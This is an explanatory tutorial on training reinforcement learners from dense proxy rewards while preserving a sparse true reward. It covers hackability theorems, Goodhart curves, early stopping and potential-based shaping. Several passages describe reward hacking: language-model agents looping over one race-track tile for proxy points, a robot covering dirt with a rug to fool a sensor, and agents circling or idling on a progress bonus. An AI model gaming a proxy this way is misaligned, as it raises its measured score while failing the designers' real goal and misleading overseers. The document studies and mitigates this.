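# Learning from a dense proxy reward while staying faithful to a sparse true reward

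## Sparse true rewards, dense proxy rewards and two learners

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Developers use it to train programs that play games, robots that handle objects and, in the later stages of their training, language models. The reward that best expresses what the designer wants is often hard to learn from. A game of chess yields one result, at the end. A program that tries to fix a software bug either passes the tests or fails them, and an unskilled one nearly always fails.

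Designers often respond with a second reward that comes more frequently but only approximates the goal, such as a reward for capturing pieces rather than winning games. The *true reward* is the signal that measures what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the substitute. Because a learner can pick up the wrong behavior from a proxy, one family of methods trains two learners on different rewards and limits how far one may differ from the other, either in its actions or in the true reward it earns.

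### States, actions and returns

A robot must get through a maze of ten rooms in a row. Each room has four doors. One leads to the next room, or out of the maze from the tenth room, and the other three end the attempt. The *state* is the situation in which the robot must act, here the room it is in. An *action* is one of its choices, here a door. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so a robot that guesses blindly chooses each door with probability one quarter. One complete attempt is an episode, which the language-model literature usually calls a rollout. The true reward is 1 for leaving the maze and 0 at every other step.

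A policy's *return* is the sum of rewards it can expect over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$J(\pi,R)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward function, $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ an average over the episodes that the policy produces. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma=0.99$ in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route is slightly better. With $\gamma=0$ only the next reward counts, so all the doors would be equally good for the robot in the first room. The *true return* is the quantity above computed with the true reward $R$, and the *proxy return* is the same quantity computed with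 the proxy reward $\tilde R$.

### Why a rare reward teaches so little

A robot that guesses blindly leaves the maze with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, or about once in a million episodes ($4^{10}$ = 1,048,576). After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that it has never succeeded. Until the first success, every episode ends with zero reward, whichever doors the robot tried. Learning algorithms strengthen actions according to the reward that follows, so they have nothing to strengthen. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a chain of states that has a reward only at its far end. Until it first reaches that end, a learner with no special scheme for exploring keeps acting at random.

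Even a computer that ran a thousand episodes per second would need about 35 years, or 1.1 trillion episodes, if there were twenty rooms instead of ten. Salimans and Chen (2018) point out in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that the time to find a precise sequence of $N$ actions by chance grows exponentially with $N$. Their example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to get the first key. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

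Language models have the same problem. A common algorithm has the model attempt one problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the update is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real bugs in software repositories. The developers stabilised the run, but when they stopped it at step 146, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Even when an attempt succeeds, a single reward at the end doesn't identify which of the model's ten or so turns deserved the credit.

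### A signal at every step

Suppose the designer now gives the robot a reward of 0.1 for each correct door. In the first room, the robot guesses correctly one time in four and gets the reward immediately. If one success is enough to learn a door, the robot fails three times per room on average, so it learns the whole route after about thirty failed episodes. This reward is *dense*, meaning that it gives information at most steps, whereas a *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step.

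In navigation and robotics, the usual dense proxy is distance to the goal. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) compares a sparse and a dense reward. Both are 1 once the robot is within a fixed margin of the goal. Anywhere else, the sparse reward is 0 and the dense reward is minus the remaining distance, for example −7 at seven metres and −6 at six. Both are highest at the goal, and the dense reward needs no extra knowledge, since the program must already compute the distance to decide whether the robot has arrived. However, a wall may force the robot to move away from the goal, lowering its dense reward, before it can approach.

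A proxy reward can help a lot, as Huang and Ontañón (2020) show in *Action Guidance*. In a small real-time strategy game, they trained a learner to produce combat units, which requires first harvesting resources and building barracks. Ten runs trained on the true reward, one point per unit, averaged 0.00. Ten runs trained on a proxy that also rewarded harvesting and building averaged 9.57 in true reward. But a badly chosen proxy can mislead the learner. In the simulated cleaning task of *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a learner reached a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0.

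Some methods overcome a sparse reward without a dense proxy. Salimans and Chen started each episode near the end of a recorded demonstration and moved the starting point backwards as the learner improved, which in a simple test cut the growth in training time from exponential to quadratic. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, replayed failed episodes as if the place where they ended had been the goal. On a puzzle that requires flipping a row of bits until it matches a target, their learner handled 50 bits, while an ordinary one handled at most 13. On their robot-arm tasks, the method even worked better with the sparse reward than with a dense one. The first method requires a simulator that can restart from any point, and the second requires a task whose goals are interchangeable. Many problems meet neither requirement.

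### Sparse is not the same as scarce

A true reward can also be hard to learn from because it is *scarce*, meaning that it could be measured on any output, but measuring it on more than a few is impractical. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained language models to write short stories and to plan experiments in AI alignment research. An expert could score any of these texts, and almost every score would be informative, but experts can't score texts as fast as a model writes them. In the experiments, a stronger model stood in for the human expert, and training directly on its scores took on the order of 100,000 of them. If a person needed twenty minutes per text, scoring that many would take more than 33,000 hours.

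In the maze, by contrast, the simulator scores every episode, but the score is nearly always zero. The proxy is needed there to steer the robot towards places where it can earn the true reward, whereas for the short stories it is needed to grade the thousands of texts that no expert will read.

The difference also affects what a second learner can do. In the maze, a policy that learns only from the true reward can train on every episode any robot produces, and the designer can check its true return at any time by running it. With a scarce reward, such a policy would soon run out of measurements, and each check would use up some of them. Ye and Benton used 100 expert scores each time they checked whether further training on the proxy had begun to make the texts worse. Some rewards are both sparse and scarce, as in drug development, where most candidates fail and each trial is expensive.

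### Two learners

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, describe two problems with training one *combined policy* on the sum of the true reward and the proxy, with the proxy weighted by $\lambda$. The best policy for the sum may not be the best for the true reward, and the right weight differs from task to task and may change during training. A second learner gives the designer a policy to compare with the combined one.

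Huang and Ontañón train one policy, the *true-reward policy*, only on the sparse reward and another, the *proxy-reward policy*, only on the dense one. At the start the proxy-reward policy chooses 95% of the actions, and its share later shrinks. Both policies learn from the same episodes, each using its own reward, so the true-reward policy learns from successes that it would rarely have found alone. The designer wants the true-reward policy at the end and uses the proxy-reward policy only to help train it.

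Other designs deploy a policy trained on both rewards and use the second learner as a baseline. Chen and colleagues, whose proxy is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, use a policy trained only on the true reward as the baseline. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) uses one trained only on the proxy. Its two learners each collect half of the episodes and train on all of them, so they need no more data than a single learner.

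However, a learner that uses another policy's episodes must reweight them. If the policy that collected the data took some action with probability 0.8 and the learner would take it with probability 0.2, the learner counts that sample at a quarter of its weight. If the probabilities are reversed, it counts the sample four times. These factors multiply over an episode, and ten factors of four come to about a million, so a few samples can outweigh all the others. Practical algorithms cap the factors, which keeps training stable but biases the estimates. These problems are a reason to keep two policies that share data fairly similar, apart from any concern about the true reward.

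### What to constrain, and relative to which policy

A designer can give the proxy reward a form that cannot change which policy is best, in which case a single learner is enough. Another option is to limit how much two policies' behaviour can differ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) trains one policy for each of several auxiliary responses from viewers, and then a policy for the main response that has to stay close to the others. A third option is to leave behaviour free but require the policy to earn at least as much true reward as some other policy does.

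Limiting distance requires a measure of it. The most common is the *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

In any room of the maze, a policy that always takes the correct door has a divergence of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ from blind guessing. The divergence of blind guessing from that policy is infinite, because a guesser sometimes opens doors that the policy never does. A designer therefore has to choose the order in which to compare them.

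Comparing door probabilities room by room can hide a large difference in where the robot ends up. A robot that takes the right door half the time, instead of a quarter of the time, leaves the maze once in 1,024 episodes instead of once in a million. The *occupancy measure* captures this. It records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big]$$

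The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it doesn't. A blind guesser reaches the third room in one episode out of sixteen, so the third room has less than a sixteenth of the first room's weight. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on the fact that a policy's return is proportional to the average reward under its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return on every reward function, including one that nobody has written down.

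A limit on either behaviour or return needs a *reference policy*. The true-reward policy is a poor reference early in a task like the maze because it has learned nothing yet, even though the proxy plays no part in its reward. Its true return is practically zero, so a floor at that level excludes no policy, and requiring the other learner to behave like it would keep that learner guessing. Lee and colleagues prefer the proxy-reward policy, arguing that when the true reward is very sparse, this policy typically earns more of it than a policy trained on the true reward alone. That reasoning fails where the proxy misleads, because if the proxy-reward policy earns no true reward, the floor is again zero.

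The remaining candidate is an earlier policy that stays fixed while the learner changes, such as a language model before reinforcement learning or a standard model of how people drive. Laidlaw and colleagues use one because they assume the true reward is unknown during training, so they can't train a policy on it or check whether the learner's true reward stays above a floor.

Finally, a training algorithm maximises a single number, so a constraint has to become part of that number. The standard device is a *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable weight $\alpha\ge 0$. To maximise the proxy return while keeping the true return above a floor $c$, the algorithm maximises

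$$J(\pi,\tilde R)+\alpha\,\big(J(\pi,R)-c\big)$$

and after each round it lowers $\alpha$ by a small step size times $J(\pi,R)-c$, never letting it fall below zero. Say the floor is 0.5, the policy earns 0.3 and the step size is 0.1. Then $\alpha$ rises by 0.02, and the true reward counts for a little more in the next round. Once the policy earns 0.6, $\alpha$ falls by 0.01. Every such adjustment takes a new estimate of the true return. A game keeps that score anyway, but where the estimate means asking an expert to read another hundred stories, $\alpha$ can move only as often as the budget allows.

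## How optimising a dense proxy can lower the true return

Constraining two learners has a drawback, so it is worth doing only if training on the proxy alone would do harm, which it often wouldn't. In the maze, a reward of 0.1 for each correct door leads the robot straight to the exit, but in the earlier cleaning task, a proxy reward left the learner with a true return of zero. Whether a proxy does harm depends on what else the learner could do to earn the same proxy reward.

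### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy return in a way that lowers, or fails to raise, the true return. The second case matters for sparse rewards, because a true return that starts at zero often cannot fall any lower.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a related property that belongs to a pair of rewards, not to a training run. A true reward $R$ and a proxy $\tilde R$ are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

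$$J(\pi,\tilde R)<J(\pi',\tilde R)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R)>J(\pi',R)$$

Optimising a proxy reward can lower the true return if the set of policies contains a pair, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 per clean room. Suppose the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The pair is then hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To increase the proxy return, the robot must then clean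 at least one more of those two rooms, so the true return can't fall even if it stops cleaning the kitchen.

Hackability is only a possibility, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it doesn't tell us whether the trained policy will be good, bad or disastrous. The definition also counts cases that hardly matter in practice. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would earn no proxy reward and a great deal of true reward, but nobody expects the robot to learn that policy at any point while training on dishes. For language models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use "reward hacking" for the outcome itself, in which training makes outputs more likely that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues add the condition that the two rewards are correlated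 under a reference policy.

### Telling it apart from failed exploration

A trained policy with little true return may have exploited the proxy, or it may never have found a reward of any kind, in which case its proxy return is low too. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a model that watches video of their attempts, uses this difference to classify failures. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 supplied the reward, most failures had high apparent success but low true success. With the paper's own specialised model, failures more often had low apparent and true success, because the rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from.

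Even with a high proxy return, a learner may have stopped at a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves although a quite different policy would earn more. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives a clear example on a five-by-five grid. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of 10, and a pit four steps away ends the episode. The pit normally gives a reward of -10. When Jueng changed that to 5, the learner ended up in the pit in all ten runs. With a discount factor of 0.95, walking to the goal was still worth more under the edited reward (6.38) than walking to the pit (about 4.0), so this was not the reward hacking Jueng first took it for. The learner had found the pit early and rarely reached the goal, because the pit ended the episode.

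With a pit reward of 20, the learner again went to the pit in all ten runs, but now the pit was worth 16.86 and was the best policy under the reward as written. Going to the pit becomes the best policy once the pit reward exceeds 7.774. The learner behaves the same way on either side of that threshold, but better exploration would fix the problem at a pit reward of 5, whereas at 20 it would only lead the learner to the pit sooner. Comparing the learned policy with the best policy under the proxy distinguishes the two cases.

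In larger tasks nobody can compute the best policy, but finding one that earns clearly more on both rewards shows that the learner has not fully optimised the proxy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a case where this test is less conclusive. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models of up to 14 billion parameters on a small race track where certain tiles pay for passing in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over one tile. At the two largest sizes, this earned about 22 points of proxy reward and almost none of the true reward, which measures progress around the track. Çağatan and Zhao blame exploration, since the models never tried a full lap. Exploration did fail, but the proxy was also too weak to correct it. A much larger model that did complete laps earned only 24 points on the proxy, so a learner that discovered laps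 would have had little reason to switch.

Testing the model before training also helps show whether training creates the bad behaviour or fails to remove it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this question and finds that gains in proxy reward were concentrated on the samples where the model was hacking. Çağatan and Zhao's models scored near the minimum on both rewards before training, so the gap between the rewards came from training.

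### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The robot that earns proxy reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom was safe only because it either always cleaned a given room or never did. Suppose it can now choose at random whether to clean a room. One policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The pair of rewards is now hackable, because the attic-only policy has the higher proxy return (0.6 against 0.5) but the lower true return (0.6 against 1.5).

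Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if all stochastic policies are allowed, some change of policy will raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank every policy in the same order or when one of them gives every policy the same return. Doubling the true reward therefore gives a safe proxy, and so does setting the reward to zero everywhere, but neither makes learning easier.

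The proof rests on the fact that returns are linear in visit counts. Write $F^\pi(s,a)$ for the occupancy measure without its factor of $1-\gamma$. Then

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

A policy is a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair, and a reward is a direction in that space. Moving from one policy to another shifts the point by some vector $d$, which changes the proxy return by $\tilde R\cdot d$ and the true return by $R\cdot d$. Unless the two rewards point in exactly the same direction, or one of them gives every policy the same return, some $d$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In the cleaning example, the proxy reward is $(1,1,0)$ and the true reward is $(1,1,1)$. The move to the attic-only policy is $d=(0.1,0,-1)$, which raises the proxy return by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.9.

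A full step of $d$ might be impossible from a given policy, but a shorter step in the same direction has the same two signs. The argument therefore needs only one policy that can move slightly in every direction. Any policy that gives each action positive probability will do, because every probability can go slightly up or down. Skalse and colleagues show that such small adjustments reach every nearby point that any policy's visit counts could occupy, so a short enough step in the bad direction is always available from such a policy.

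The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving it. The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for such a list there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor gives them all the same return, though it may not make learning any easier. This result doesn't cover training that makes small adjustments to a policy's probabilities, since such training doesn't choose from a finite list.

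A discrepancy constraint, which limits how far a policy may move from a reference, usually still allows small moves in every direction, so it can't make a hackable proxy unhackable. It can limit the loss in true return, because a small change in visit counts changes every return only slightly. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that developers have to restrict the set of policies or limit the optimisation. Their theorem doesn't show how likely training is to lower the true return, or by how much.

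### Why the true return often rises first

In many training runs, the true return rises with the proxy return at first, then falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains the pattern with the same geometry of visit counts.

The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A learner that improves its proxy return as fast as possible starts inside the solid and moves straight in the proxy reward's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true return rises too. Eventually the learner hits a face and can only slide along it. Sliding still raises the proxy return, but the true return falls if the new direction is more than 90 degrees from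 the true reward's, which may happen.

Suppose a kitchen robot can wash dishes and polish the worktop. The proxy reward is 1 for each hour of either job. The true reward is 1 for an hour of washing and −0.5 for an hour of polishing, because polishing wears the surface away. There are enough dishes for one hour of washing, and the robot can polish for up to three hours. Since both jobs earn the same proxy reward, the fastest way to raise the proxy return from zero is to increase the time spent on each equally. After one hour of each, the proxy return is 2 and the true return is 0.5. The dishes have then run out, so the proxy return can rise only through more polishing. At three hours of polishing, the proxy return is 4 and the true return is −0.5.

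The true return doesn't always fall when the path hits a face. If polishing were worth +0.5, for example, the true return would keep rising to 2.5. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is small. It becomes more likely as training goes on, because each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction.

Karwowski and colleagues tested whether optimising a proxy lowers the true return in small simulated environments, using random pairs of rewards and a range of proxies between them. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy more strongly. That percentage is a poor guide to how often a designed proxy fails, because people don't choose rewards at random. They also solved each environment with a standard planning algorithm, whereas a neural network trained on samples may not follow the steepest path to higher proxy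 return.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive a similar curve for proxies that omit part of the true objective. In their example, a content recommendation service has four aims: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The aims compete for limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, with 5 of each. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement is highest with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. As the system optimises this proxy, the total rises while there is spare capacity to use, then falls once the system takes resources from the omitted aims. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions on how the aims trade off, the loss has no limit if an omitted aim can fall far enough.

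### What an early-stopping rule has to know

If the true return rises before it falls, a designer could stop training at the peak. The difficulty is to recognise the peak without measuring the true return. Karwowski and colleagues use the fact that the proxy return grows more slowly per unit of distance once the learner slides along a face. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the two rewards. Their rule stops at policy $\pi_i$ as soon as the next step would satisfy

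$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}}-F^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert\tilde R\rVert$$

The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance in visit counts. On the right, $\lVert\tilde R\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector after removing any part that changing the policy could not affect.

If we treat hours as visit counts in the kitchen example, the first stretch raises the proxy return by 2 over a distance of $\sqrt 2$, or 1.41 per unit. The second raises it by 2 over a distance of 2, or 1 per unit. The angle between the rewards $(1,1)$ and $(1,-0.5)$ is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The rule therefore stops the robot at the end of the first stretch, where the true return is the highest on its path.

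The same rule would also stop a robot whose polishing was worth +0.5, if the designer knew only that the angle was at most 72 degrees. That robot would finish with 1.5 instead of 2.5, because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall. In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop in every case, but it gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. It suits tasks in which avoiding a decline matters more than performing well.

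The rule requires the visit counts of successive policies and enough knowledge of the environment to work out which parts of the reward a policy can affect. A program can calculate both in a small grid, but in a large task it has to estimate the visit counts from episodes, which is slow and noisy. Above all, the rule requires a valid bound on the angle. A bound that is too large stops training too early but preserves the guarantee, while with one that is too small, the learner may in the worst case lose as much as it would without the rule.

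An expert who can score behaviour could help to estimate the angle between the proxy and true rewards, but the bound on that angle has to cover all behaviour, including kinds nobody has seen yet. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes language models towards outputs that were rare in the grader's training data, where the grader's scores no longer follow quality. An angle measured on ordinary outputs would be too small for these rare ones.

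### When progress pays better than arrival

Most dense proxies pay for progress, such as a ladder climbed or a checkpoint passed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how little of this it takes to ruin a policy. Their example has three states:

| State | True reward per step | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | The agent can stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with probability $\epsilon$ |
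| Intermediate step | −1 | The agent can stay, or move on to the goal |
| Goal | $M$ | The agent returns to the common state |

The agent should earn as much as possible per step in the long run. Suppose $M=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. An agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one at the intermediate step and one at the goal. It earns 99 in 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. In general, this average is $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$.

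Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 5 for each visit to the intermediate step, a twentieth of the reward at the goal, and is otherwise correct. The agent that keeps moving receives 105 in 102 steps, an average of 1.03, while an agent that reaches the intermediate step and stays there receives 5 at every step. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to stay forever, which gives a true average of −1, the worst that any policy can get. Staying is the best policy for the proxy whenever the reward for each visit exceeds $\epsilon M/(1+\epsilon)$, here 0.99, or about 1% of the reward at the goal.

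The trap depends on the agent valuing the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the intermediate step is worth 50 and moving on is worth at least 95, so the agent goes to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 500 and moving on is worth about 203, so the agent stays.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make a task vulnerable. The agent can't return to the goal often, and it can stay at or keep repeating a promising step that has little worth in itself. Tasks with sparse rewards commonly have both, since reaching the goal usually ends the episode. The agent then collects a progress reward while it is close to the goal and stops collecting it on success. The underlying mistake is to treat value as reward. A state near the goal is valuable because of one future reward, and a proxy that rewards every visit to that state counts the future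 reward repeatedly.

In the ten-room maze, a small change is enough for optimising the proxy to lower the true return. So far the robot could only go forward. Suppose it can also walk back, and that it earns 0.1 each time it goes through a correct door. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, going straight to the exit gives a discounted return of about 1.9, including the final reward of 1. Walking in and out of the second room for ever, without reaching the exit, gives about 5.0.

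Real agents have behaved similarly. Marklund and colleagues cite a bicycle-riding agent that was rewarded for getting closer to its destination and rode in circles, and a boat that hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing its race. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there.

In the Montezuma's Revenge case, the bonus on the ladder was unintentional. People who compare two short clips of play tend to prefer the one that leaves the player in a better position, even if it contains no reward. The standard method for learning a reward from these choices assumes that they reflect only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people compare single moves in this forward-looking way, the learned reward equals the value of each state. In the three-state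 example with $\epsilon=0.01$, the agent then gets stuck for any goal reward above about 1.01. Their theorems about getting stuck cover only this example, and they offer the games as illustrations of the same mechanism. One known remedy, potential-based shaping, adds reward when the agent makes progress and subtracts it when the agent loses ground.

### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Hilda Osei built a task in which the learner can raise a sensor's reading without cleaning. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time, or cover the dirt with a rug. The true reward is 1 for each unit delivered to the bin. The proxy is a sensor that counts the cells, excluding the bin, that don't look dirty, so its reading starts at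 20 and can reach 24.

Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt averaged a sensor reading of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the one that delivered dirt to the bin averaged a reading of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. The sensor readings therefore don't distinguish cleaning from hiding, and hiding is quicker. In Jueng's terms, this proxy has a real defect that better exploration wouldn't fix.

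Osei then trained a neural network for 500 episodes on changes in the sensor reading, plus a shaping term that guided it towards dirt and the bin. Its final policy covered two cells, delivered nothing and ended with a reading of 23. A second agent trained with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt and another 2 if it ended the episode carrying dirt. It also reached 23, never used the rug and delivered two of the four units.

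The penalty comes with an exact identity. Let the cost be 1 for each covered unit and 1 for a unit still in the robot's hands at the end. Then in every episode

$$\text{rise in the sensor reading}=\text{true reward}+\text{cost}$$

Each unit of delivered dirt adds 1 to both the reading and the true reward. Each covered or undelivered unit adds 1 to both the reading and the cost, and untouched dirt adds nothing to any of the three. If a designer could cap the cost at $K$, the true reward would therefore be at least the rise in the reading minus $K$. One way to cap it would be to disable the rug after $K-1$ uses, since the robot can end the episode holding at most one unit. Osei proves this bound but didn't train an agent under such a cap.

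For the penalised agent, the reading rose by 3, with two deliveries and a cost of 1. The agent therefore ended the episode holding a unit it had not delivered, although the paper describes its policy as never abandoning units in this way. For the proxy-only agent, the paper gives a rise of 2 and a cost of 2. A rise of 2 from 20 would make the final reading 22, so one of the reported figures must be wrong.

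The comparison between the agents is also uneven. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the paper describes only for that agent. The penalty alone was apparently not enough, because in an earlier version the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations with new experience, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent. Both agents trained on one fixed layout, so the penalty's effect on other layouts is unknown.

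The larger limitation is that Osei had to name both exploits in advance. By the identity, the rise in the reading minus the cost is the true reward, so anyone who can write down a complete cost already has the true reward in another form, even though Osei stresses that the agent never received it during training. If the robot could also block the sensor, the reading would rise without adding to the cost, and both the identity and the guarantee would fail.

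## Designing the proxy so that it cannot overrule the true reward

Osei's penalty covered only the exploits Osei had listed in advance. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described a kind of dense bonus that needs no such list. A designer can add it to the true reward of any task without changing the best policy.

### A bonus that cancels around a loop

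In lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that can be in any of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. This changes the total reward for riding one position forward and one back from −2 to 1, so without discounting, a bicycle that repeats this forever collects more reward than it would from any trip to the goal.

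The remedy is to give the four positions *potentials* of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and make the extra reward equal to the change in potential. A move forward still adds 3, but a move back now subtracts 3, so the round trip again has a total reward of −2. The extra reward also cancels over longer loops, because a route that returns to its starting point gains and loses the same amount of potential.

In general, a potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted potential after the step minus the potential before it:

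$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that visits the states $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_N$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

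This fits the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or gives them all the same return. The true reward plus the bonus meets the first condition, and the bonus alone meets the second. Unlike a reward of zero everywhere, the bonus gives information at each step. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the designer assumes nothing about the true reward or how the environment responds to actions.

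In the version of the maze where the robot can walk back, a flat bonus of 0.1 per correct door gave the robot more reward for walking in and out of the second room than for leaving the maze. Suppose instead that the first room has a potential of 0, the second 0.1, and so on up to 0.9 in the tenth, with a discount factor of 0.99. Going through the first door then gives a proxy reward of 0.099. Walking back gives −0.1 one step later, which is −0.099 after discounting, so the loop adds no net proxy reward. The robot still receives between 0.091 and 0.099 for each of the first nine correct doors.

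### Where the episode stops

If an episode ends after a finite number of steps, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish, and its value depends on the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. A learner moving from a state with zero potential earns $100+10\gamma$ for entering the first and $1000\gamma$ for entering the second. If the discount factor is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the learner prefers the second state, even though its true reward is 0.

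The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. In the maze, taking a wrong door in the fifth room then reduces the robot's reward by 0.4, which cancels the bonuses it collected on the way there. The rule also applies when a time limit ends an episode. This is easy to overlook because the last state is then an ordinary one. Grześ notes that this state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

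The guarantee covers only the reward that the designer adds the bonus to. Osei's cleaning robot also trained with a shaping term, but the term was added to a faulty sensor reading that already rewarded hiding dirt.

### The same best policy, but not always faster learning

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, object that leaving the optimum unchanged doesn't make learning easier. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of algorithms, make an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. The bonuses that follow a visit to state $s$ telescope to $-\Phi(s)$, whichever action the learner took there. Because this sum is the same for every action, the bonuses don't change the average update. They do change how noisy the individual updates are, and Gupta and colleagues prove that the noise can increase.

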